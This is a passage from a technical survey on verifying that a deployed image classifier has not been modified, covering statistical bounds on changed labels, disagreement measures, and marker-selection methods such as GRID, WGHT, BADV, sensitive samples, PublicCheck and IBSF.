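Changes in labels are often much easier to detect than changes in accuracy. For the ONNX Runtime version of ResNet 50, Rane gives a 95% interval of 3.65% to 4.53% for the share of labels that changed. On the same images, the interval for the change in accuracy is −0.51 to +0.22 percentage points, so Rane could not tell whether accuracy had gone up or down, even though hundreds of labels had changed.

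When no label in the sample changes, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true share of changed labels, p, may be above zero. A better approach is to calculate an upper bound on p. If the owner draws n inputs at random, the probability that none of their labels has changed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. After 300 queries with no changed label, the 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. If the true share were any higher, 300 random queries would reveal a change at least 95% of the time.

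Rane found that none of the 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision changed any labels. For the image models, each tested on 7,854 images, the upper bound on the share of changed labels is 0.04%. A service that handles a million images a day could therefore still return up to 400 changed answers daily.

The bound also depends on how the owner chose the inputs. It assumes random draws, and an owner hunting for tampering has good reason to pick inputs that are unusually likely to change. *The Vulnerability Window* has a simple model of which ones those are. Let m be the original model's margin, meaning the lead of the winning answer over the other one, and suppose that quantisation adds random noise of typical size σ to it. The answer flips when the noise is large enough to reverse the lead, so:

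P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. A tie flips half the time, a margin of one σ flips 16% of the time, and a margin of three σ about once in 700. Across 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, at least 88.9% of the flips had margins below two σ, as *The Vulnerability Window* reports.

From a pool of 2,000 training images, Rane made one set from the 200 with the smallest margins and another from 200 random images. LiteRT's 8-bit ResNet 50 changed 51 labels in the low-margin set and 10 in the random set, so Δ was 25.5% and 5% respectively. On the full 7,854 test images, Δ for the same modification was 2.42%. An owner who used the low-margin figure to estimate Δ on users' images would overestimate it about tenfold, and one who picked only easy images would underestimate it.

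Even a properly random sample gives no information about inputs outside the population it was drawn from. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree on a test set because its inputs are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify the differences between models. A trojan is the extreme case, because if no test image contains the trigger, Δ may be 0 on the test set and close to 1 on images with the trigger.

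Resubmitting the same images does not improve the bound. An owner who submits the same 300 images every day for 30 days makes 9,000 queries but checks only 300 inputs. The repeats help to catch a change made later in that period. An owner who still has the original model can tighten the bound by drawing new images and running them through both versions. The sample also has to stay secret, since an attacker who knew it could adjust the modification until all 300 labels matched the original model's.

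### Other measures of changed outputs

Researchers have invented Δ many times under different names. Klabunde and colleagues call it disagreement, and they list its other names as churn, jitter and Hamming prediction difference. Engineers who update models regularly and worry about customers getting a different answer after each update commonly call it churn. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022), a collection of commercial services' answers over several years, uses prediction overlap, the share of inputs whose label is the same at two dates. This is 1 − Δ, so an overlap of 97% means that 3% of the labels have changed.

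Several measures adjust Δ for what one might expect. The simplest divides it by one model's error rate. Another places it on a scale from 0 to 1 between its lowest and highest possible values:

(Δ − |e − e′|) / (min(e + e′, 1) − |e − e′|)

For the models with 90% and 91% accuracy, this is (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.19 − 0.01) = 0.5. These adjustments help when comparing pairs of models whose accuracies differ greatly, but the owner needs correct labels to compute them.

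Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and needs no correct labels. Suppose a door camera labels 1% of faces "admit" and the rest "refuse", and someone replaces it with a program that admits 1% of faces at random. The two will still agree about 98% of the time, simply because both nearly always refuse, and Δ will be only about 0.02. If pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is:

1 − Δ/(1 − pₑ)

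Here pₑ is 0.9802 and kappa is about 0, so the two models agree no more than unrelated classifiers would. For a classifier with one rare and important label, kappa can expose a replacement that looks minor by Δ.

When the service returns probabilities, the owner can detect changes that leave every label intact. Bhojanapalli and colleagues propose a measure called surrogate churn. For each input, it divides each model's probabilities by that model's largest probability, raises the results to a power α, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models. These values are then averaged over all inputs. As α grows, the measure approaches Δ. For the toy classifier whose crossing moved from 4.5 to 4.7, Δ is 0 on all ten inputs. On input 5, where the probability of "high" fell from 73% to 65%, surrogate churn with α = 1 is 0.09.

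*HAPI*'s confidence movement also uses probabilities. It is the earlier confidence in a label minus the later confidence, averaged over the inputs whose label stayed the same. A positive value means that average confidence fell. If a business accepts answers with over 90% confidence and sends the rest to a human reviewer, a general fall in confidence would give the reviewer more work even if no label changed. But rises and falls cancel in the average. In the toy classifier, the same modification lowered confidence in every "high" answer and raised it in every "low" one. Confidence fell by 8.5 points for input 5 and rose by 7.1 points for input 4, yet the confidence movement over all ten inputs is only 0.2 points. Averaging the absolute changes would avoid this.

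### Measuring which mistakes have changed

Δ gives the number of changed labels but not their direction. In a confusion matrix, the entry C(i, j) is the share of inputs whose correct label is i and which the model labels j, so the diagonal holds the right answers. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) measures change by subtracting the old matrix from the new one. The diagonal entries of the result add up to the change in accuracy, and the others show which mistakes have become more or less common, such as when a speech service now labels "four" as "five" more often.

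When the correct boundary is 6, the toy classifiers with crossings at 4.5 and 6.5 are equally accurate, but the matrix can distinguish them because the first mislabels one number as "high" and the second mislabels one as "low".

Some changes cancel even in the confusion matrix. If the old model misread one stop sign as a speed limit and the new model makes that mistake on a different stop sign instead, two labels have changed but the matrix is the same. Each changed label moves one input from one cell to another in the same row, so half the sum of the absolute changes in the matrix is at most Δ, but may be well below it.

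Estimating a matrix takes many queries, and commercial services charge for each one. Chen, Cai and colleagues designed an algorithm called MASA to reduce the number. The user needs the old confusion matrix, a large labelled dataset and a budget of N queries. MASA then works as follows:

1. It divides the dataset into groups by correct label and by difficulty, using a cheap model's confidence as a rough guide to difficulty.
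2. It queries two random inputs from each group and records the labels.
3. From these it estimates an uncertainty score for each group, σ² = 1 − the sum of the squared shares of each returned label. This is the probability that two random inputs from the group get different labels.
4. It picks the group where another query should help most, sends one random input from it, and updates the estimates. It repeats this until the budget runs out.
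5. It combines the groups' results, weighted by size, and subtracts the old matrix.

The best possible division of the budget gives each group a number of queries proportional to its size multiplied by σ. Suppose half the images show dogs, which the service labels "dog" 95% of the time and "cat" otherwise, and half show cats, which it labels "cat" or "dog" equally often. Then σ is about 0.31 for the dogs and 0.71 for the cats, and of 1,000 queries about 300 should go to dogs and 700 to cats. Nobody knows σ in advance, so in step 4 MASA picks the group with the highest value of:

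(p/k) × (σ̂ + (a/k)^¼)

where p is the group's share of the dataset, k the number of queries it has had so far, σ̂ its estimated uncertainty and a a constant. The second term in the brackets is large for groups with few queries, which stops MASA from neglecting a group because of an unlucky start.

Chen, Cai and colleagues tested MASA on twelve combinations of service and dataset in which accuracy had changed by more than one percentage point. To bring the matrix's overall error under 1% with 95% probability, random sampling needed between 15,200 and 20,800 queries. MASA needed between 1,100 and 10,300, which was 51% to 94% fewer. The user can also give certain mistakes more weight, so the owner of a traffic-sign classifier could devote most of the queries to detecting misread stop signs.

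The method suits services with few classes. With 1,000 classes and three levels of difficulty, there are 3,000 groups, and the mathematical guarantee on the method's error applies only above 12,000 queries.

MASA is also inefficient for detecting whether anything has changed at all. It compares a sample of new answers with an old summary, so the estimated matrix will differ slightly from the old one by chance even if the service is the same. An owner who stored the original label for each image, and whose model is deterministic, can avoid this problem by comparing the labels directly.

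## The detection problem and the number of queries it takes

An owner usually wants to know whether a classifier has changed at all before asking how much. Le Merrer and Trédan define their Problem 1 as detecting that the model is not stable. A new label on one marker is enough to detect this, so the owner can stop querying as soon as one appears.

Matching labels never give the owner a similar reason to stop. There are 1,024 ways to label the numbers 0 to 9 "low" or "high", and each matching answer rules out half of those that remain. After nine matching answers, only the original classifier and a version that differs on the number not yet queried are left. The owner can rule out the second only by querying that number or knowing that nobody could have made such a change.

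### False alarms and misses

A check can raise a false alarm about an unchanged model, or it can miss a change. False alarms cannot happen with a deterministic classifier, so every error is a miss.

The owner of a deterministic classifier can add as many markers as the budget allows and still treat a single changed label as proof that the classifier has changed. This makes the owner's task easier than most statistical testing. In medical screening, for example, extra tests catch more disease but also wrongly flag more healthy people. If the classifier were not deterministic and each label had a 1% chance of changing by itself, a key of 459 markers would raise a false alarm 99% of the time.

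### Limiting the possible changes

The toy classifier labels inputs of 5 and above "high". Suppose an attacker can only move this threshold. Any upward move changes the label of 5, and any downward move changes the label of 4, so querying these two inputs is enough to establish whether the classifier is the original at that moment. If the attacker can change each label separately, the owner must query all ten inputs. A weaker limit on the attacker reduces the number of queries by less. For instance, if every modification changes at least three labels, querying eight inputs is enough, because the two remaining inputs can't account for all the changes.

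Learning theorists have studied the same problem as one of teaching. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) describe a teacher who knows the right classifier and shows a learner labelled examples. A teaching sequence is a list of labelled examples that fits only one classifier in a given class. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the classifier that is hardest to teach. Like the teacher, the model owner knows the right classifier, which is the original, and wants a list of labelled inputs that rules out every other classifier the host might be running.

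Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, uses a threshold classifier to show how a teacher's knowledge reduces the number of examples needed. A teacher who knows the threshold can teach it with two examples, one on each side. Someone searching for an unknown threshold among the numbers 0 to 9 could need four queries, even when halving the possibilities each time.

Goldman and Kearns also give an example in which every input is necessary. Their class contains a classifier that labels every input positive and, for each input, another that labels only that input negative. To teach the all-positive classifier, the teacher must show every input, since any omitted one could be the exception. Each of the other classifiers can be taught with one example, the input it labels negative. Similarly, if the label of any single input could have changed, an owner must query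 every input to confirm that the model is still the original, but a single query on the changed input is enough to reveal a change.

An owner never needs more markers than there are possible modifications, because one marker per modification is enough. If the owner worries only that the host will swap in one of three model files, the owner can run all three, for each one find an input on which it differs from the original, and rule them all out with at most three queries. This works only if the list includes the exact file the host would use. Rane's two 8-bit builds of the same network disagreed on 3.44% of test images, so a marker that detects the owner's 8-bit build might not detect the host's.

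One input can expose several modifications, so fewer markers than modifications may be enough. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest teaching sequence is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together include every item on a list. Here the items are the possible modifications, and each input corresponds to the set of modifications it exposes. This problem is NP-hard, as is testing whether two networks agree on all inputs.

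A stricter kind of list, the universal identification sequence, distinguishes every classifier in the class from every other. For the toy thresholds, it contains all ten inputs, because neighbouring thresholds differ on just one input. An owner who wanted to keep the same markers through every authorised update would therefore need ten instead of two.

Nobody has a usable list of everything an attacker could do to a large neural network. Le Merrer and Trédan describe an ideal algorithm that would produce a single input whose label changes under every possible attack, and they think it very unlikely that anyone will find one. No such input can exist if the attacker is unrestricted, because the attacker can leave its label alone and change the label of another input.

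The owner can use far fewer queries by accepting some probability of missing a modification. If a modification changes 10,000 labels out of a million, the owner needs 990,001 queries to be certain of detecting it, but only 459 random queries to reduce the chance of missing it to 1%.

### Cost and sensitivity

Le Merrer and Trédan judge a key K by its number of markers, |K|, and its sensitivity, which is the probability that at least one marker gets a new label. Each check takes one query per marker. The owner wants few queries because cloud services charge for each one and a long series of test inputs might attract the host's attention. But adding markers can only raise sensitivity, so the owner has to trade sensitivity against the number of queries.

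Their formal definition of sensitivity doesn't specify what is random. It gives sensitivity as the probability that K contains an input x with M(x) ≠ M′(x), "∀M′", meaning for every modified model M′. But for a given key and a given pair of deterministic models, either some marker's label changes or none does, so the probability has to come from a random choice, which could be of the markers or of the modification.

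One fix is to draw the markers at random and assume the worst possible modification. If an attacker changes the label of one input to the toy classifier, two random markers will include that input 20% of the time, whichever input the attacker picks. The fixed key {4, 5} does worse by this measure, since it never catches an attacker who changes the label of 8. For an image classifier, any key of practical size has almost no chance of detecting the worst-case modification, because the attacker might change the label of just one possible image.

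The other repair is to average over modifications. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, assume that the change in the weights, ΔW, comes from a probability distribution Φ. They define the expected sensitivity of an input x as:

S(x) = the average, over ΔW drawn from Φ, of D(f(W, x) ‖ f(W + ΔW, x))

Here f gives the model's probabilities for all classes, W is the original weights, and D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

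This average is well defined, but it differs from Le Merrer and Trédan's quantity. It scores one marker at a time, and a large shift in the probabilities can leave the top label unchanged. The direct fix is to average a whole key's chance of detection over Φ. Suppose the toy classifier's owner thinks that 90% of modifications move the threshold and 10% rewrite one random label. The key {4, 5} detects all of the first kind and a fifth of the second, so its sensitivity is 92%. If the two kinds are equally common, the sensitivity falls to 60%.

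Bai and colleagues estimated this second average in experiments. For each of six types of tampering, they made ten modified models and tested each model 100 times, each time with markers picked at random from a pool of 1,000. A test succeeded if any label changed. The detection rate for a type is the share of successes in its 1,000 tests, which treats Φ as a random choice among the ten models. An owner can weight the six rates by how likely each type seems, but the result will describe accidents and routine cost-cutting better than a capable attacker, who will look for a modification the owner is likely to miss.

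### How many markers a key needs

For a particular modification, let p be the triggering ratio, the probability that a marker's label changes. If the markers trigger independently, all s markers in a key miss it with probability (1 − p)ˢ, so:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − p)ˢ

For a sensitivity above some target c, (1 − p)ˢ must be below 1 − c. Taking logarithms gives s × log(1 − p) < log(1 − c). Since log(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

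s > log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

With c = 0.99 and p = 0.5, the right-hand side is 6.64, so the owner needs 7 markers. With p = 0.01, it is 458.2, so the owner needs 459. Le Merrer and Trédan give 6 and 458, which fall slightly short of the target. For example, six markers at p = 0.5 have a sensitivity of 98.4%.

| Triggering ratio p | Markers for 95% sensitivity | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
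| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

The probability of a miss falls exponentially as the key grows. For a given sensitivity, the size of the key is roughly proportional to 1/p, although Le Merrer and Trédan call the relation between p and s exponential. When p is small, 99% sensitivity requires about 4.6/p markers. Making markers ten times as likely to trigger therefore cuts the key to about a tenth of its length, while going from 99% to 99.9% sensitivity requires only 50% more markers.

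When the owner draws markers at random from a test set, p equals the difference Δ between the two models on that set. One of Rane's quantised versions of ResNet 50 changed 2.42% of test labels, so a random key would need 188 markers for 99% sensitivity. On the images with the smallest margins, Δ was 25.5%, so 16 markers drawn from those images would be enough.

The owner has to choose p before knowing what the modification will be, and the test reaches its target sensitivity of 99% only for modifications that trigger markers at a rate of at least p. The probability that a passing model is unmodified differs from the test's sensitivity because it also depends on how likely tampering was beforehand. If the owner initially puts the chance of tampering at 10%, a pass with 99% sensitivity lowers it to about 0.1%. If the real sensitivity was only 40%, a pass lowers it to about 6%.

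The formula can overestimate how many markers are needed to detect a very small modification. In one experiment, Le Merrer and Trédan floored an MNIST network's weights at 0.004, and accuracy on the 10,000 test images fell by 0.02 percentage points. At least two labels must have changed, yet no marker triggered in either of the two kinds of key they tried. If exactly two labels changed, a key of 100 random test images would have had a 2% chance of including one of them. For 99% sensitivity the formula gives 23,024 markers, more than twice the number of images available, because it assumes independent draws, which can pick the same image repeatedly. An owner who never repeats an image needs 9,000.

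### When markers overlap

Markers can also depend on each other in ways that matter even when the pool is much larger. Suppose the toy classifier's threshold moves by two places, up or down with equal probability. The inputs 4, 5 and 6 each change label half the time, so the formula gives any two of them a sensitivity of 75%. But 4 and 5 detect every move, because one of them always changes, while 5 and 6 detect only half, because they always change together.

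Near-duplicates waste queries in the same way. With p = 0.05, the formula gives 100 markers a sensitivity of 99.4%. If the markers are ten groups of ten almost identical images, and the outputs within each group change together, the true sensitivity is about 40%.

Averaging p over different modifications can make the key too small. Suppose half of all modifications trigger 50% of markers and half trigger only 1%. The average is 25.5%, for which the formula gives 16 markers. Those 16 will almost always catch the first kind but will catch the second only 15% of the time, so the overall sensitivity is 57% instead of 99%. The owner should therefore calculate the key's size from the smallest p that matters.

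The formula works well for random draws against a single modification. He et al. found that detecting a compressed image classifier took 126 ordinary images for a miss rate of 1%, 189 for 0.1% and 252 for 0.01%. Each tenfold reduction in the miss rate took another 63 queries, which is what the formula gives when p is about 3.6%.

An owner can do better than random draws by choosing markers that activate different parts of the network. For any input, many of the network's neurons output zero. Changing the weights that lead out of those neurons cannot affect the answer, because zero times any weight is zero. As He and colleagues note, markers that leave the same neurons inactive will miss the same changes.

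Their remedy starts with a pool of candidate markers. They first pick the candidate that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly add the one that activates the most neurons still inactive. On a face-recognition model, ten markers chosen this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons. The other 800 stayed inactive, so an attacker could alter the weights leading out of them without changing any of the ten labels.

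The 2019 version of the work shows how much this helps. The table compares the measured miss rate for two markers with the rate the formula gives if the second marker is independent of the first and equally good.

| Modification | One marker misses | Two markers miss, by the formula | Two markers miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in a face-recognition model | 5.93% | 0.35% | 0.22% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 12.26% | 1.50% | 0.04% |
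| Stop signs misread as one particular sign | 2.20% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Compressed image classifier | 48.93% | 23.9% | 15.56% |

The measured rate is lower in every row, which suggests that the second marker tends to catch what the first misses. The second marker may also sometimes be better on its own, which can't be ruled out because He and colleagues do not report its separate miss rate. When markers were selected at random from the same kind of pool, one marker caught about 73% of modifications in the first stop-sign attack and two caught 92.9%, close to the 92.5% expected if the markers were independent.

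The benefit is less certain for longer keys. In one set of runs, 8 coverage-chosen markers missed the compressed classifier 0.04% of the time, compared with 0.33% by the formula. But in a much larger set of runs, He and colleagues needed 8 markers to reach a miss rate of 1% and 18 to reach 0.1%, so the rate fell more slowly than it would if the markers missed independently. That is still far fewer than the 189 ordinary images needed to reach 0.1%.

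More recent methods also look for variety but measure it differently. *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) spreads its markers over different parts of the decision boundary. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) works with language models and picks prompts whose internal representations lie far apart. It defines a key's joint sensitivity as the sensitivity of its most sensitive marker. A varied key therefore scores no higher than ten copies of its best marker, so the definition leaves out the benefit that variety is supposed to bring.

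The 2024 experiments indicate more directly how far markers depend on each other. Bai and colleagues simulated an attacker who had obtained 1,000 markers made by the owner's method, and trained modified models to keep the original labels on all of them. Detection fell to zero with those markers, but it fell by only about 10% with a separate set of 1,000 made from different source images.

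## Choosing inputs whose labels change when the model is modified

An owner can keep the key short by choosing markers whose labels change easily. Ordinary test images are a poor choice because anyone who modifies a classifier discreetly tries to preserve its accuracy on them. They may even retrain it to do so, as He and colleagues did with the compressed classifier in their experiments. Most test images also lie far from the decision boundary, so a small modification is unlikely to change their labels.

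Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, measured how often modifying an image classifier changes its labels on ordinary images. They produced 270 modified models using six types of modification, including quantisation, a trojan and bit-flipping. On average, a modification changed the labels of 7.1% of ordinary images. At that rate, the owner needs to check 63 such images for a 99% chance of detecting a modification.

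Since 2018, researchers have tried several ways to find or make better markers for image classifiers. The methods differ in how much the owner must know about the original model.

### Static, jittered weights and weak adversarial examples

Le Merrer and Trédan compared three algorithms with a baseline called SM, short for "strawman". SM draws images at random from the test set and records the original model's labels for them, so the owner needs only ordinary inputs.

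GRID uses randomly generated images instead of real ones. For an MNIST key, it sets each of an image's 784 pixels to black or white at random, so the result looks like static. Training holds the decision boundary in place near real digits because a misplaced boundary there reduces accuracy, and a careful attacker avoids moving it there for the same reason. Far from any digit, the boundary's position does not affect accuracy on real digits, so Le Merrer and Trédan expected modifications to move it a good deal there. To make a key, the owner only needs to know the input format and have the original model label the images.

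WGHT uses a copy of the original model to choose markers. It labels every test image with the copy, adds a random number between −ε and +ε to each of the copy's weights, and labels the images again. The images whose labels change become markers. If there are too few, the owner raises ε.

The toy classifier shows why this finds inputs near the boundary. It answers "high" when 2x − 9 is positive, so its two weights are 2 and 9. With ε = 0.1, the score of input 5, which is 1, can change by at most 5 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, so its label stays the same, as does every other input's. With ε = 0.25, the score of 5 can change by up to 1.5 and the score of 4, which is −1, by up to 1.25, so either label may flip. The label of input 6 cannot flip, because its score is 3 and can change by at most 1.75.

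A single round of jitter cannot flip the labels of both 4 and 5, because it moves the crossing in only one direction. In a large network, the same jitter moves different parts of the boundary in different directions, so one round gives a more varied set of markers. Le Merrer and Trédan use one round, but an owner could run several and pool the results.

BADV builds its markers from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model mislabel them. It uses a standard recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

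x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(M, x, y))

Here J is the loss that training minimises, which is high when the model M gives little probability to the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The method then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

An attacker wants ε to be large enough to fool the model on most images. At ε = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the method makes the model mislabel 97.5% of MNIST test images. BADV instead starts with a very small ε and raises it only until the labels of enough images for the key have changed. Those images are at most a small step past the boundary, so a slight movement of the boundary may put them back on the other side. For one of the MNIST networks, an ε of 0.04, about ten of the 256 brightness levels, was enough.

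The table lists what each algorithm requires, in addition to the original model's labels for the markers.

| Algorithm | Markers | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| GRID | random black-and-white images | the input format |
| SM | random test images | some ordinary inputs |
| WGHT | test images that flip when the weights are jittered | ordinary inputs and the original's weights |
| BADV | slightly altered test images that have just changed label | ordinary inputs, the original's weights and its layout of layers |

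An owner who trained the model has everything listed in the last column, while a customer who has only queried it can use GRID or SM.

### How the four did on digits and faces

Le Merrer and Trédan tested the algorithms on three MNIST networks: a plain multi-layer network, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, and a recurrent network, which processes the image as a sequence. They modified each one by quantisation, by flooring, by fine-tuning on 300 images and by watermarking. None of these changes lowered accuracy by much more than one percentage point. Each key had 100 markers, and they ran every experiment ten times.

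SM's triggering ratio stayed below 0.02 for every network and every modification. 100 queries with SM's markers did not reveal quantisation of the plain or recurrent networks.

BADV did best on average. On the recurrent network, flooring triggered 79.1% of its markers and watermarking 86%. GRID came second overall, even though it uses no information about the model. WGHT's results varied by network. On the plain network, fine-tuning triggered about half of its markers and flooring 38.5%, but on the recurrent network WGHT was the weakest of the three new algorithms. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that the recurrent network is robust to small changes in its weights, since it also learned much more slowly, taking about 900 passes through the training data instead of 10.

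WGHT's result for flooring on the plain network probably overstates how well it works. The jitter changed each weight by up to 0.07, and flooring changed weights by up to 0.0727, so the trial modification was very similar in size to the real one. The fine-tuning result is better evidence, because fine-tuning changes the weights in a different way.

A separate test used a published trojan for a convolutional MNIST network, which comes in two versions. The first lowered accuracy from 93.97% to 93.40%. It triggered 0.052 of SM's markers and 0.456 of GRID's, and the second version gave almost the same ratios. If markers trigger independently, ten queries detect the first version with these probabilities:

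SM: 1 − (1 − 0.052)¹⁰ ≈ 42%

GRID: 1 − (1 − 0.456)¹⁰ ≈ 99.8%

SM would need 86 markers to reach 99% sensitivity, while GRID would need 8. GRID detected the trojan using images of random static, even though the owner knew nothing about the trigger. This worked because the retraining that planted the trojan also moved the decision boundary in places unrelated to the trigger.

Le Merrer and Trédan then tested five large image models, with between 4 million and 144 million weights. This test was narrower, comparing only WGHT and SM, with flooring as the only modification. The test images showed faces of people the models had not learned to recognise, which did not matter because a marker does not need a correct answer.

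The weakest flooring triggered neither WGHT's markers nor SM's, and the next level triggered only WGHT's. Every higher level triggered more of WGHT's markers than SM's, by a factor of up to 15 on VGG19, a slightly larger variant of VGG16. These results support using WGHT on large networks, at least against flooring, but they don't show whether BADV and GRID would still outperform it there.

### Following the gradient of the output

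WGHT tests how a model's outputs on an image change after one random change to the weights. He et al. instead calculate how sensitive those outputs are to the weights in general, then alter the image to increase that sensitivity.

The owner would like to find the input x that maximises the change in the outputs when someone changes the weights from W to W + Δw:

‖f(W + Δw, x) − f(W, x)‖²

Here f(W, x) is the model's list of outputs, one for each class, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared changes. The owner doesn't know Δw. But for a small Δw, the output for class i changes by roughly its gradient, ∂fᵢ/∂W, multiplied by Δw. A longer gradient tends to mean a larger change, whatever Δw turns out to be. He and colleagues therefore define the sensitivity of x using only the gradients:

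S(x) = the sum, over all classes i, of ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖²

If we take the probabilities of "high" and "low" as the toy classifier's outputs, S is about 2.0 for input 5, 1.3 for input 4, and below 0.2 for every other input. Choosing the inputs with the largest S therefore gives the two on either side of the boundary, where the probabilities change fastest.

Choosing inputs with the largest gradient finds labels that flip easily only because the outputs are probabilities. For the raw score 2x − 9, the squared length of the gradient is x² + 1, which is largest for input 9. That input's score moves the most when the first weight changes, but it is also the furthest above zero, so its label is the hardest of the "high" labels to flip.

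To make a marker, He and colleagues start with a natural image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise S. They stop after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the image has drifted too far from the original. They limit the drift because artefacts become more visible as sensitivity grows. When computing S, they count only the weights in the last layer, arguing that this layer affects the output most and that all the attacks they know of must alter it. From 500 such images, they pick a few that together activate as many neurons as possible.

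Even two markers picked this way miss fewer modifications than two independent markers would. The advantage grew as He and colleagues added a few more markers against the compressed classifier, which was the hardest to detect. Five markers missed it 0.83% of the time, compared with 2.8% if they had been independent.

He and colleagues also counted how many markers an owner needs for a given miss rate.

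| Modification | Target miss rate | Ordinary images | Sensitive samples, random pick | Sensitive samples, picked for coverage | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs misread as one particular sign | 1 in 100 | 77 | 3 | 2 | 38.5-fold |
| Stop signs misread as one particular sign | 1 in 100 million | 309 | 11 | 3 | 103-fold |
| Trojan in a face-recognition model | 1 in 100 million | 74 | 10 | 4 | 18.5-fold |
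| Compressed image classifier | 1 in 100 | 126 | 20 | 8 | 15.8-fold |
| Compressed image classifier | 1 in 100 million | 502 | 78 | 31 | 16.2-fold |

The 103-fold reduction in key size is the largest reported, and it applies to one attack at an extremely strict target miss rate. Most of the reduction comes from using these images, which cuts the key from 309 markers to 11. Choosing them for coverage then cuts it to 3. At a miss rate of 1 in 100, which is more than enough for many owners, the reduction ranged from about 10-fold to 42-fold across the four attacks.

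### Finding the boundary by queries alone

Gradients with respect to the weights are available only to somebody who has the weights. A broker who resells access to a model, or a customer who pays for it, may want to check it too. Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *PublicCheck*, designed markers that such people could use, with a trusted third party making the markers and handing them out. The method needs an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks: the encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. Each marker then takes five steps:

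1. Encode an ordinary image.
2. Find the smallest change to the code that gives the rebuilt image a different label. The search uses only the original model's answers. It tries random changes and moves towards those that shrink the lead of the current class.
3. Add random noise of about this size to the code many times, and rebuild an image each time. Some of these images land just inside the boundary and others just outside.
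4. Discard any that look too unlike ordinary images of the class the model assigns to them, according to an automatic measure of visual similarity.
5. Pick one of the remaining images at random and store it with its label.

Changing the code alters features such as texture or colour, whereas changing the pixels directly tends to add speckle.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three trojan attacks and on pruning, a form of compression that removes the least important connections. With five markers, they detected every modified model. With one marker, the detection rate for trojans was 76% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and above 88% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They attribute the higher rate on CIFAR-100 to the more complicated boundary that a network needs for more classes. Randomly chosen images detected the trojans about 10% to 20% of the time.

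They also varied how close to the boundary the noise in the third step kept the markers. The results are direct evidence that this closeness matters for detecting changes to the model.

| Spread of the noise | Detected with 1 marker | With 2 | With 5 | Seconds to make a CIFAR-10 marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1% | 95.7% | 100% | 7.8 |
| 0.05 | 59.0% | 94.9% | 100% | 2.1 |
| 0.10 | 44.5% | 87.9% | 95.5% | 1.3 |
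| 0.50 | 30.3% | 53.4% | 84.3% | 0.6 |

In the bottom row, the markers detect modifications at almost exactly the rate independent markers would, which the formula gives as 51% for two markers and 84% for five. Nearer the boundary, the second marker helps more than independence predicts. At the tightest setting, two independent markers would detect 88% of modifications, but the actual rate was 95.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that each new marker tests a different part of the boundary. Another possible reason is that their markers lie on both sides of the boundary, as inputs 4 and 5 do in the toy classifier, so if it moves away from one marker, it may move across another.

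Wang and colleagues report that two PublicCheck markers detected compression in 98% of cases on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.4% for two of He and colleagues' sensitive samples. This comparison may be unfair. The 84.4% matches the 15.56% miss rate in He and colleagues' own paper, which used a smaller network and compressed it by storing the weights less precisely. If Wang and colleagues took the figure from there, the two methods were tested on different modifications.

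A plausible reason why sensitive samples are poor at detecting compression is that pruning removes the connections that contribute least to the output, as judged from activations or gradients. Sensitive samples are chosen using similar signals to respond to the weights that matter most, so pruning tends to change the weights to which they respond least.

Anyone who makes markers only by querying a model also risks querying one that has already been changed. An owner who has the original weights avoids this risk and, as Bai and colleagues argue, has little reason to ignore the information in them.

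### Inputs where several classes tie

PublicCheck looks for inputs near a boundary between two classes. Bai and colleagues propose intersecting-boundary-sensitive fingerprinting (IBSF), which looks for inputs where K classes have about the same probability. They argue that these inputs make better fingerprints as K grows.

A simple calculation shows why inputs with nearly tied classes might reveal a modification. Suppose K classes have almost equal scores on an input, and the modification adds an independent random amount to each of those scores. The class that the original model returned then has a 1/K chance of still scoring highest, so the label changes with probability 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten.

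Bai and colleagues argue differently. They start from their expected sensitivity S(x) and use cross-entropy to measure how far a modification shifts the model's probabilities. Let yᵢ be the original probability of class i and Δyᵢ the amount by which a modification changes it. Then:

S(x) = −the sum, over all classes i, of (yᵢ + E(Δyᵢ)) × log yᵢ

where E(Δyᵢ) is the average of Δyᵢ over all the modifications that might happen. To calculate it, the owner would need to know how likely each modification is. Bai and colleagues avoid this by assuming isotropy, meaning that a modification is equally likely to move the nearby boundary in any direction. The changes then cancel on average, so E(Δyᵢ) = 0 for every class, which leaves:

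S(x) = −the sum, over all classes i, of yᵢ × log yᵢ

This is the Shannon entropy of the original model's output, a standard measure of uncertainty. When K classes each have probability 1/K and the rest have probability 0, it equals log K. It is therefore larger for a three-way tie than for a two-way tie, and largest when every class is equally likely.

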